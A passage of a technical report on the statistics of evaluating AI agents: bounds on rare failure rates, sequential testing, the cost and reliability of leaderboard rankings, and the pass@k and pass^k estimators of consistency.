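The Bayesian method allows direct probability statements about the agent. With the uniform prior and 200 clean runs, the probability that the failure rate is below 1.5% is about 95%, and the probability that the next 200 runs will also be clean is about 50%. These probabilities depend on the prior, and when there are no failures the data do little to offset it. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and lowers the one-sided bound after 200 clean runs from 1.5% to just under 1%. That bound excludes a failure rate of 1%, although an agent with that rate has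 a 13% chance of producing 200 clean runs. A tester who has to justify a safety claim to someone else may prefer the exact bound, which does not depend on a prior.

### The dispute over normal-approximation error bars

Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended the normal approximation at a time when many benchmark results had no error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that results need error bars. However, they argue that the approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually understates the uncertainty for smaller ones, which are becoming more common because difficult, specialised questions are expensive to write.

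Bowyer and colleagues tested these interval methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results). They measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but the normal approximation reached only 92.5% even with 100 results, and did worse with fewer. Wilson and Bayesian intervals were close to 95%. Clopper-Pearson intervals had at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider them wider than necessary and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

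Miller would argue that the normal approximation extends easily to more complicated data, such as several questions about the same passage of text. Bowyer and colleagues tested the standard adjustment for grouped questions and found that its coverage was still too low when there was little data. They accept that the approximation is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large samples, so there is no need to work out how much data the approximation requires.

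In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) made a wider comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. For yes-or-no results, Arawjo simulated 12 success rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. Average coverage was 95.3% for Wilson, 97.6% for Clopper-Pearson and only 83.7% for the t-interval, a slightly wider version of the normal approximation. The t-interval's coverage rose from 72% with 15 results to 91% with 100.

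The gap was much smaller on real data. When Arawjo drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks, the t-interval's coverage was 91.5%, against 95.8% for Wilson. The t-interval does worst at extreme rates, and 7 of the 12 rates in the simulations were at or below 10% or at or above 90%. In its worst case, the t-interval contained the true rate only 16.6% of the time. This is expected, because the interval has zero width when a sample contains no failures, and 15 runs at a failure rate of 1 in 50 have a 74% chance of containing none.

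Neither study covered much of the range that matters for rare failures. The lowest rate in Arawjo's simulations was 1 in 50, and very few of the rates that Bowyer and colleagues drew would have been below 1 in 100. When failures are rare, whether the normal approximation works depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten thousand runs contain one failure on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. A nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation would then contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

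The case for Wilson over Clopper-Pearson is also weaker here. Both papers favour Wilson because its coverage is close to 95% on average over many possible rates. Someone making a safety claim about one agent cares more about the worst case. In Arawjo's simulations, the lowest coverage was 90.8% for Wilson and 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson. After 200 clean runs, the one-sided Wilson bound is 1.3%, but an agent with a failure rate just above that would have nearly a 7% chance of producing 200 clean runs. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound of 1.5% keeps that chance at 5% and is only slightly wider, so there is little to gain from an approximation.

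### Stopping when the result looks good

These intervals all assume that the number of runs does not depend on the results. Suppose an agent's failure rate is exactly 1 in 100. A tester calculates the 95% upper bound after every run and plans to stop and report success as soon as the bound drops below 1 in 100. The earlier table shows that this can happen at run 299 with no failures, run 473 with one, run 628 with two, or run 773 with three.

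The chance of a false success at run 299 is 5%, as intended. But if there has been a failure by then, the tester continues and may still reach a false success later. The later stopping points add 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points, so by run 773 the total is about 11%. If the tester has an unlimited budget, a false success is eventually certain, because a random sequence will at some point have a stretch with few enough failures.

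Restarting the count after a failure has the same effect. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without failing, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. If a developer has changed how the agent behaves, the count should start again. But if the changes have no effect and the report includes only the last attempt, the bound is invalid.

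Stopping early does no harm once the remaining runs cannot change the verdict. For example, a tester who requires 299 clean runs can stop at the first failure.

Broadwater suggests stopping once the estimate has stabilised, which in that study took about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. This may save money when failures are common, but it is risky when they are rare, because the estimate stays at zero until the first failure. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of getting through its first 50 without a failure, in which case the tester would stop with an estimate of zero.

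### Wald's sequential test

With the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester can look at the results after every run. The test compares two possible failure rates, which the tester chooses in advance. Suppose they are 1 in 1,000, which would be acceptable, and 1 in 100, which would not. After each run, the tester calculates how probable the results so far would be at each rate and divides the probability at 1 in 100 by the probability at 1 in 1,000.

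The ratio is the probability of the results so far if the agent fails in 1% of runs, divided by their probability if it fails in 0.1%. It starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.990/0.999, or about 0.991, because a clean run is slightly less likely at the higher rate. To keep the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the agent at about 5% each, the tester stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19, and rejects the agent, or when it falls to 1/19, and accepts it.

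With no failures, the tester accepts the agent at run 326. This is 27 more runs than the simple test needs, because this test allows the tester to continue after a failure. With one failure, the tester accepts the agent at run 581, and each further failure delays acceptance by about 255 runs. One failure is never enough to reject the agent, because it can raise the ratio only to 10. The tester rejects the agent if a second failure occurs by run 185 or a third by run 440, and similar limits apply to later failures.

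A test with a fixed number of runs would need 628 runs to keep both error rates below 5%, and would accept the agent if it failed at most twice. The sequential test takes a little over 400 runs on average if the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 240 if it is 1 in 100. If the agent fails in one run out of ten, the sequential test would usually reject it after about 20 runs.

How much Wald's test reduces the number of runs depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the test to check whether an agent has become worse after a change, and reports 78% fewer runs in all three scenarios tested. Elsewhere the paper gives the reduction as about 50%. Both figures are plausible, but neither is a general property of the method.

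*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) calculates how far sequential testing can reduce the number of runs. To distinguish two failure rates 20 percentage points apart, with strict limits on error, a fixed-length test needs 105 runs and a sequential test needs about 63 on average. No method could average fewer than 56. For a gap of one percentage point, that minimum rises to 22,942. But a few hundred runs are enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100, which is also a gap of about one point, because the ratio between the two rates matters more than the difference when failures are rare. The minimum of 22,942 appears to apply to failure rates near one half, where the number of failures varies much more from one test to the next.

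Accepting the agent does not show that its rate is 1 in 1,000 or lower. If the true rate is between the two, such as 1 in 250, either verdict is possible and the test tends to take longer. A single test also has no maximum length, so testers usually need to set one. Bhardwaj's framework has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the evidence is too weak to pass or fail the agent. This is more honest than choosing whichever verdict the results are closer to when the money runs out.

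### Bounds that stay valid after every run

A tester can use Wald's test to choose between two failure rates, but they may want an upper bound that they can check at any time. A *confidence sequence* provides one. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, whose guarantee covers the whole series. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true rate, so the tester can stop for any reason and report the latest one.

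The extra freedom widens the intervals by an amount that depends on the method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide when to stop sampling responses to a prompt. After n samples, its interval extends on each side of the observed rate by √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the allowed chance of error. With δ at 5%, the upper bound after 200 runs without a failure is about 12%, eight times the ordinary bound. Getting the upper bound below 1% takes about 32,300 runs without a failure, compared with 299 for the ordinary bound.

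This formula is a poor choice for rare failures because it allows for as much variation as a failure rate of one half would produce. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the bound from the rule of three shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

A confidence sequence based on the binomial probabilities does much better. For each possible rate p, the tester divides the average probability of the results over all rates from 0 to 1 by their probability at p, and rules out p once this ratio reaches 20. If p is the true rate, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler playing a fair game, who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The tester therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever ruling out the true rate, however often they check the results.

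After n clean runs, the average probability is 1/(n + 1), so the upper bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n equals 1/(20(n + 1)). For 200 clean runs the bound is 4.1%, and it takes 984 clean runs to bring it below 1 in 100. A tester who knows in advance which limit they need to show can use the 299-run test or Wald's test and do hundreds fewer runs. The confidence sequence is more useful when the tester doesn't know in advance how strict the limit must be or how many runs they can afford.

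## Ranking agents from one run per task

Public leaderboards run each agent once on every task in a suite, which this report calls a *pass*, and rank the agents by the share of tasks they solve. The case for using a single pass, rather than running each task thousands of times to bound its failure rate, is that runs are expensive, there are many agents to cover, and most users only want to know which agent is better.

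### What it costs to cover many agents

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The runs make up one pass for each combination of model, harness and benchmark, and cost about $40,000 in total.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers many agents because earlier results were hard to compare. Only two of its nine benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of its models in the same harness. A benchmark could also take weeks if its tasks ran one after another, so leaderboards fell behind new releases. HAL spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours. It also reports both accuracy and cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 solved 30% and o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the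 cost. Users can find cheaper alternatives like this only if the leaderboard covers many agents.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected HAL's costs for seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | Median cost of a pass | Highest cost of a pass | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | Fixing software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
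| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
| Online Mind2Web | Web browsing | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |

One pass through all seven costs about $800 for a typical agent. The price depends heavily on the model and harness. A single run on the short version of SWE-bench Verified cost between $0.08 and $32.

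More recent prices are in the same range. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs for three frontier models. One pass through all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935, or $1.43 to $1.87 per run. The most expensive pass listed, Claude 5 on SWE-bench Multimodal, cost $2,270. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median run cost $0.44 to $2.47 for four leading agents, according to *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026).

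Repeating the runs multiplies these costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight passes instead of one would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. For $40,000, HAL could have tested roughly one model eight times instead of nine models once. HAL has since paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability, so its maintainers now think covering many models isn't enough.

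### Why an order might be enough

Ndzomga argues that people mostly use benchmarks to choose between models or harnesses, which requires only a ranking. The scores themselves are misleading because the tasks are a convenience sample, many graders accept wrong answers, and the score mixes the model's ability with the harness's. More runs would not fix any of these problems, but a flaw that shifts every agent's score by the same amount does not change the ranking.

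The argument is weaker when a flaw affects some agents more than others. Dong and colleagues examined how fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified fared under stricter tests. These tests rejected 10.8% of one agent's passing fixes and 23.2% of another's, with the other agents in between.

The strongest statistical support for single-run rankings comes from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the reliability of each benchmark's ranking from 30,859 runs, most of them from HAL. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the agents rather than from the particular tasks and chance. A value of 1 means that new tasks of the same kind would produce the same order. For agents as defined here, a fixed model in a fixed harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on HAL's nine benchmarks.

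For models alone, the reliability of the ranking was only 0.148 to 0.841, because a model that does well in one harness may do badly in another. Adding tasks barely helps. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability from 0.148 to 0.153. A leaderboard with one or two harnesses can therefore be much more reliable for ranking the agents it tested than for ranking the models inside them.

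A leaderboard can have high reliability and still put some pairs of agents in the wrong order, because reliability depends on how spread out the agents' scores are overall. Suppose the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and chance variation in each agent's score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The reliability is 15² / (15² + 2²), or 0.98, but two agents whose true scores differ by one point will come out in the wrong order 36% of the time. In Hardy and colleagues' combined ranking of models, the probability that a model is better than the one just below it was often close to one half.

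### Smaller suites that keep the order

If only the order matters, a leaderboard may not need every task. Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier agents' runs. The idea comes from item response theory, a statistical model of exam questions. A task that all agents solve, or that none do, can't help rank them. If a task's pass rate is p, the information it gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

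Ndzomga tested this filter and several alternatives on eight benchmarks. Each method chose tasks using the results of one group of agents, and Ndzomga checked how well those tasks predicted the full results of a second group. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 when they match exactly, was between 0.90 and 0.96. It stayed in this range even when the second group used a harness that no agent in the first group had used.

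Predictions of the scores themselves were much less robust. R², the share of the variation in full scores that the predictions capture, was 0.90 when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time. It fell to 0.65 for a new harness and to 0.54 with a random fifth of the agents held out together.

The 30–70% filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks and saved a median of $94.50 per pass on the short version of SWE-bench Verified. It failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the range. Older benchmarks that ask a language model one question at a time have been shrunk by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in the same order, according to Hugging Face, whereas agent benchmarks can be shrunk by a factor of 3.5 at most.

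Choosing tasks at random often works nearly as well as the filter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, both averaged a correlation of 0.98. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a paper on choosing agents within a budget, also cites evidence that random sampling is hard to beat for systems nobody has tested. But an unlucky draw can be much worse. On Online Mind2Web, the correlation for random subsets went as low as 0.54.

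With a new harness, even the best selection method for each benchmark put one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order, on average. This follows from the average Kendall's τ of 0.80, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order.

Ndzomga's correlations also overstate how well a small suite would predict the order of agents in a new set of runs, because the reduced and full scores come from the same runs and most HAL results have only one run per task. An agent that got lucky on a retained task benefits in both scores. If all agents were equally good and differed only by luck, the score on a random half of equally difficult tasks would still have a correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71, with the full score. The reported correlations are well above this, so the reduced suites do capture real differences between agents.

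Shi and colleagues keep every task but stop runs early. Their program ends a run once the outcome seems clear, for example when an agent keeps making the same edit and getting the same error. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 points. The resulting ranking of 16 agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.991 with the ranking from full runs.

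### How many passes it takes to tell two agents apart

The main objection to single-run rankings is that chance can easily produce the differences they report. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten runs of each of 12 configurations on SWE-bench Verified and calculates how many runs a fair comparison needs.

Suppose the true scores of two agents differ by d points, and each agent's score from one pass has a standard deviation of s. The average of n passes has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between the two agents' averages has a variance of 2s²/n and a standard deviation of s√(2/n).

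To keep the chance of finding a difference between equal agents at 5%, the tester accepts a difference only if it is more than z_a = 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing this threshold when the difference is real, d must be another z_b = 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. This gives

d = (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n), so n = 2(z_a + z_b)²s²/d²

The median standard deviation across the 12 configurations was 1.5 points. At that value, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8 passes, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of passes. Detecting 1 point would take 8 passes at the smallest standard deviation in the experiment, 0.7 points, and 51 at the largest, 1.8 points.

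The table also shows how often the worse agent would score higher if each agent had only one pass.

| True difference | Worse agent scores higher, one pass each | Passes needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32% | 36 |
| 2 points | 17% | 9 |
| 3 points | 8% | 4 |
| 5 points | 1% | 2 |
| 10 points | almost never | 1 |

With one pass each, the smallest difference a tester could detect reliably is about 6 points. The formula treats s as known, so a tester who must estimate s from a few passes needs slightly more passes.

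At June 2026 prices, nine passes through SWE-bench Verified for each of two agents would cost about $13,000 to $17,000. Thirty-six passes each would cost about $51,000 to $67,000, more than HAL spent on its entire leaderboard.

Each pass over a smaller suite takes fewer runs but gives a noisier result. A pass over a random tenth of the 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points instead of 1.5, so detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 90 passes instead of 9. The total number of runs is the same either way. Ndzomga's filter can do better than a random subset because it drops the tasks that contribute least to the differences between agents.

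### When reruns change the order

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimisation, ran eight agents three times on every task. Hy4-Preview came first in every round, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second and Hy3 last. The agents in between swapped places with their neighbours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, came fifth, then seventh, then sixth. Two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order from one round to the next.

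How much scores vary between passes depends on the agent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the causes of 90 failures in large software systems. With the smaller model GPT-6 Luna, the Codex harness solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three passes. A simpler harness that lets the model query the data directly solved between 66% and 71%. With only one pass each, either harness could have come out ahead.

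With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex scored between 86.7% and 87.8% and the simpler harness between 81.1% and 85.6%, so Codex would have scored higher whichever passes were compared. The agents solved 32–36% of cases in some passes but not others with Luna, and 7–8% with Sol. Detecting a difference of a given size may therefore take fewer passes with stronger models, although the differences at the top of a leaderboard also tend to be smaller.

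Potatmitis and colleagues ran reasoning systems 30 times each and compared individual runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The best prompting strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of comparisons, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%. These systems are simpler than most agents, but a leaderboard that ran each of them once could also misrank them.

The noise is much larger when there is only one task. In the flight-delay experiment described earlier, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that a larger model was clearly better on average over 52 runs with each of three harnesses. But when they compared one run of each model, the smaller model won 28% of the time. The harnesses differed less than the models did. When they compared averages of three runs, the weaker harness came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases, and they estimate that telling two harnesses apart would take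 39 to 113 runs of each.

Some benchmarks now repeat part of their evaluation. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications that change over time, ran closed models three times and open models once. It warns that gaps of about 0.01 in its grade, such as the one between Fable 5 and Kimi K3, do not establish a ranking.

The problem is most serious at the top of established leaderboards. Dong and colleagues compared the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified as of September 2026. All ten scored within 3.6 points of one another, and adjacent agents differed by at most 1.4 points. They found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs, using a test that could reliably detect differences of about 6.3 points. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were also tied. One run per task was more informative in September 2024, when the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed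 three distinct groups.

Dong and colleagues recommend replacing ranks with tiers, groups of agents that the benchmark can't distinguish. They also suggest recording more than pass or fail. In one Terminal-Bench task, where the agent has to speed up a program, three models passed in every run, but one had a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two had 1.3 times. The grader already measured the speedup but discarded it. Such measurements are possible only for some tasks, about 20% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

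### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Giving two agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. If each agent had its own random selection of tasks, one might score higher because its tasks were easier. With shared tasks, a difficult task lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference.

Suppose agent A solves 300 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 310, a difference of 2 percentage points. If they worked on separate tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points. If they worked on the same tasks, only the tasks that exactly one of them solved contribute to the difference. Say B alone solved 65 tasks and A alone solved 55. The standard error is then √120 / 500, or 2.2 points, so a 2-point difference could still easily be due to chance.

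Pairing can't remove the randomness between runs, because each agent's draws are independent of the other's. When each agent's score on a pass has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this randomness alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 2.1 points, nearly all of the 2.2 points that remain after pairing. The estimates of 9 and 36 passes already assume that both agents work on the same tasks, so pairing doesn't reduce them.

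A paired comparison also requires each agent's result on each task, which most leaderboards don't publish. Ndzomga asks them to release a single file with one row per agent-task pair.

### Rare failures need the tasks that rankings discard

The tasks that work best for ranking agents are poorly suited to studying rare failures. A task with a pass rate of 99.9% provides about 1/250 as much information about ability as one with a pass rate of 50%, so the 30–70% filter removes it. But people hand tasks like this to an agent without checking the result, and an occasional failure can do a lot of damage. If nearly every agent can tidy the project folder from the earlier example without deleting a protected file, that task isn't useful for ranking them.

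The filter uses the pass rate across earlier agents, so a strong new agent may succeed nearly every time on some of the tasks the filter keeps. One run per task is far too few to estimate how often the agent fails on them, because after a single clean run the 95% upper bound on a task's failure rate is still 95%. Stopping runs early also misses any failure that would have happened in a later step, such as deleting a file. Shi and colleagues' program predicts the outcome correctly for about 95% of the runs it stops on SWE-bench Verified. That is accurate enough for a ranking, but its errors would far outnumber failures that happen once in 1,000 runs.

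Single runs can at least show that a failure exists. When Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search HAL's logs, they found that agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs takes 2,995 runs without a failure, as calculated earlier. At the median of $3.26 per run for the short, 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, that comes to about $9,800 for one task. The same money would pay for 60 agents to run all 50 tasks once. Showing the same for all 50 tasks would cost about $490,000 for a single agent, roughly 12 times HAL's original budget.

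At the June 2026 prices for the full SWE-bench Verified, testing one task would cost between $4,300 and $5,600. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would cost ten times as much. Leaderboard operators can't spend this much on every agent and task, but a company that plans to run one job a million times may find it cheap.

### What a false improvement costs

Defenders of single-run rankings can reply that most ranking errors don't matter, because errors are common only when two agents are nearly equal, and a user who picks the wrong one then loses a point or two of accuracy. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* similarly evaluates whether the chosen agent is affordable and whether its accuracy can be distinguished from that of the best affordable alternative, rather than trying to reproduce the whole order.

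This is a good defence for a user who chooses once between agents with similar prices. It is weaker when the apparently better agent costs more. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 in one harness and $1.86 in another. A company that switched to the expensive harness because of a two-point lead that was only luck would waste $1.78 on every job. Nine passes per agent instead of one would have cost an extra $11,000 to $15,000 at SWE-bench Verified prices, and the company would lose that much within about 6,400 to 8,400 jobs.

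False improvements also accumulate during development. Suppose a team tries many changes to its agent, and one in ten raises the true score by 2 points while the rest do nothing. The score from one pass has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the team compares one pass before and after each change and keeps every change that seems to gain at least 2 points, about three-quarters of the changes it keeps will be useless. If it instead runs nine passes before and after and keeps only the gains that pass the usual significance test, the useless share falls to about a fifth, and the team keeps 80% of the useful changes instead of half.

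Picking the best of many results makes the problem worse. If ten versions of an agent are equally good and each gets one pass, the highest score will be on average about 2.3 points above their true score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* warns that whole lines of research may start from differences like this. It accepts that repeated passes are a burden for academic groups, but argues that badly informed decisions are a greater one in the long run. It does not quantify that greater burden, and whether repeated passes are worthwhile will depend on how much money or work follows from the decision.

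A user who needs one good result may not need a ranking. In a study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, three attempts were far too few to tell which harness was better. But when they simulated making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules and keeping the one that scored best on the data available to the agent, the typical result improved by 0.0081 on their scale. Switching to the larger model improved it by 0.0091.

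Testers who need a ranking can save money by working in two stages. Hugging Face describes Flash-HELM, a procedure for language models that tests every model briefly, then tests only the leading ones extensively. With 20 agents, one pass each followed by nine new passes for the best three would take 47 passes, compared with 180 for giving every agent nine. The final comparison should use only the new passes, because the agents that reached the second stage were probably lucky in the first.

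How much this saves depends on how close the agents are. One pass can safely eliminate only agents at least about 6 points behind the leader, and the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified are all closer than that. Taking all ten to the second stage would require 110 passes, or about $88,000 at $800 each, and could still leave differences of one point unresolved. It then makes more sense to treat the agents as tied and choose between them on price, or on how often they fail at the user's own task.

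## Reporting consistency and confidence in agent benchmarks

Someone who gives an agent the same job every day needs it to succeed every time, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it will. Suppose two agents each average 90% on a ten-task suite. The first always solves the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so a company can give that task to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The second has a 10% chance of failing each task, so somebody has to check all its work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone can't distinguish such agents, and that benchmarks should measure consistency separately.

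### pass@k and pass^k

The most common measure of consistency comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model simulates the customer, and the agent uses tools to read and change the company's database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything required.

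Code-generation benchmarks already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. This measure suits a programmer who can test k candidate programs and keep one that works, but a customer whose refund has gone to the wrong card can't discard the failed attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

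*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) objects similarly to pass@k for agents that operate ordinary software, because each run changes the application's state. It adds that on a benchmark that never changes, pass@k equals the expected success rate of a program that stores one successful run and replays it blindly.

If a run of a task succeeds with probability q, the task's pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k and its pass^k is q^k. Testers have to estimate both from c successes in n runs. The unbiased estimators are

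pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. The pass^k estimator is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The pass@k estimator is the share of groups with at least one success. For a suite, the tester calculates the estimate for each task and then averages.

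Suppose 8 of 10 runs succeed and k is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimated pass^5 is 22%. Only two runs failed, so every group contains at least one success and the estimated pass@5 is 100%.

A popular shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.8^5, or 33%. The practitioners' guide *Pass@k vs Pass^k* presents this as the formula. Milletarì and Kundu show that the shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky result raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, its true pass^5 is 33%. Over many tests of ten runs each, the shortcut would average 41% and the unbiased estimator 33%.

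### Why the suite average can't replace pass^k

The same shortcut produces much larger errors when testers apply it to a whole suite. The table compares its estimates with the measured pass^k for four agents. The first two rows come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the third from Yao and colleagues, and the last from *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), which tests language models on Chinese chess endgames.

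| Agent and benchmark | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k | pass@1 to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 8 | about 61% | – | about 25% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chinese chess | 3 | 22.1% | 38.7% | 5.9% | 1.1% |

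DeepSWE-preview solves about a third of the tasks on one attempt and just over half within five attempts, but it solves only 15.5% five times in a row. The shortcut gives 0.5% for that last figure, which is about 30 times too low.

Raising pass@1 to the power k underestimates pass^k unless q, the agent's chance of solving a task in one attempt, is the same for every task. Suppose an agent always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other. Its pass@1 is 50%, and 0.5^5 is about 3%, but its pass^5 is 50% because it solves the first task on every attempt. For k = 2, pass^2 equals the square of pass@1 plus the variance of q across the tasks.

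In the Chinese chess experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played each of 119 winning positions three times. It won once on 20 positions, twice on 19 and all three times on 7. Chai and colleagues compare these counts with the 16, 21 and 9 expected if it won each game on those 46 positions with probability 57%, the share of those games it won. But that share overestimates the probability, because they selected only positions with at least one win. With a probability of 50%, the expected counts among 46 such positions are 20, 20 and 7, almost exactly those observed. The results therefore look like those of an agent that wins about half the time on some 53 of the positions and never on the rest, so its average of 22% across all 119 does not match its win rate in either group.

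*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calls pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. Neither is a confidence limit, and both depend on k. Pass^k falls towards zero as k grows on any task the agent sometimes fails, so a pass^3 from one benchmark can't be compared with a pass^8 from another.

Some benchmarks divide pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from ability. *SEATauBench* (2026), which translates customer-service tasks into Southeast Asian languages, does this with k = 3 and treats a ratio of 1 as consistent performance. With k = 5, the ratio would be 0.45 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.77 for Devstral-2. The ratio is informative only alongside pass@1, because a model that fails on almost every task can still have a ratio of 1. In the chess experiment, Mistral Large 3 did so by winning all three games from one position and none from the other 118.

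### Ten successes in ten runs

pass^k was designed for agents that fail often, and it says little about rare failures when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds in ten runs out of ten, its estimated pass^8 is 100%. The exact 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%, and an agent with that success rate has a pass^8 of only 9%.

After n runs without a failure, the 95% lower confidence bound on pass^k is 0.05^(k/n). A tester needs 228 such runs to show with 95% confidence that pass^8 is at least 90%, and 2,385 to show that it is at least 99%.

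The standard error doesn't warn of this problem. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate for one task as the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

[C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k))

The estimate averages over many overlapping groups of k runs. The term in square brackets is the probability that two groups chosen at random share exactly r runs. Two such groups contain 2k − r different runs, so all of them succeed with probability q^(2k − r), compared with q^(2k) for two groups that share no runs. The difference is the extra variance due to the shared runs. Since q is unknown, testers substitute the observed success rate. After ten successes in ten runs, that rate is 1 and the estimated variance is zero.

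For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the true pass^8 is 43%, but the estimate from ten runs has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. The estimate can only be 100% (if every run succeeds), 20% (if one fails), 2% (if two fail) or zero (if more fail). This agent would score 100% in 35% of ten-run tests and 20% in 39% of them.

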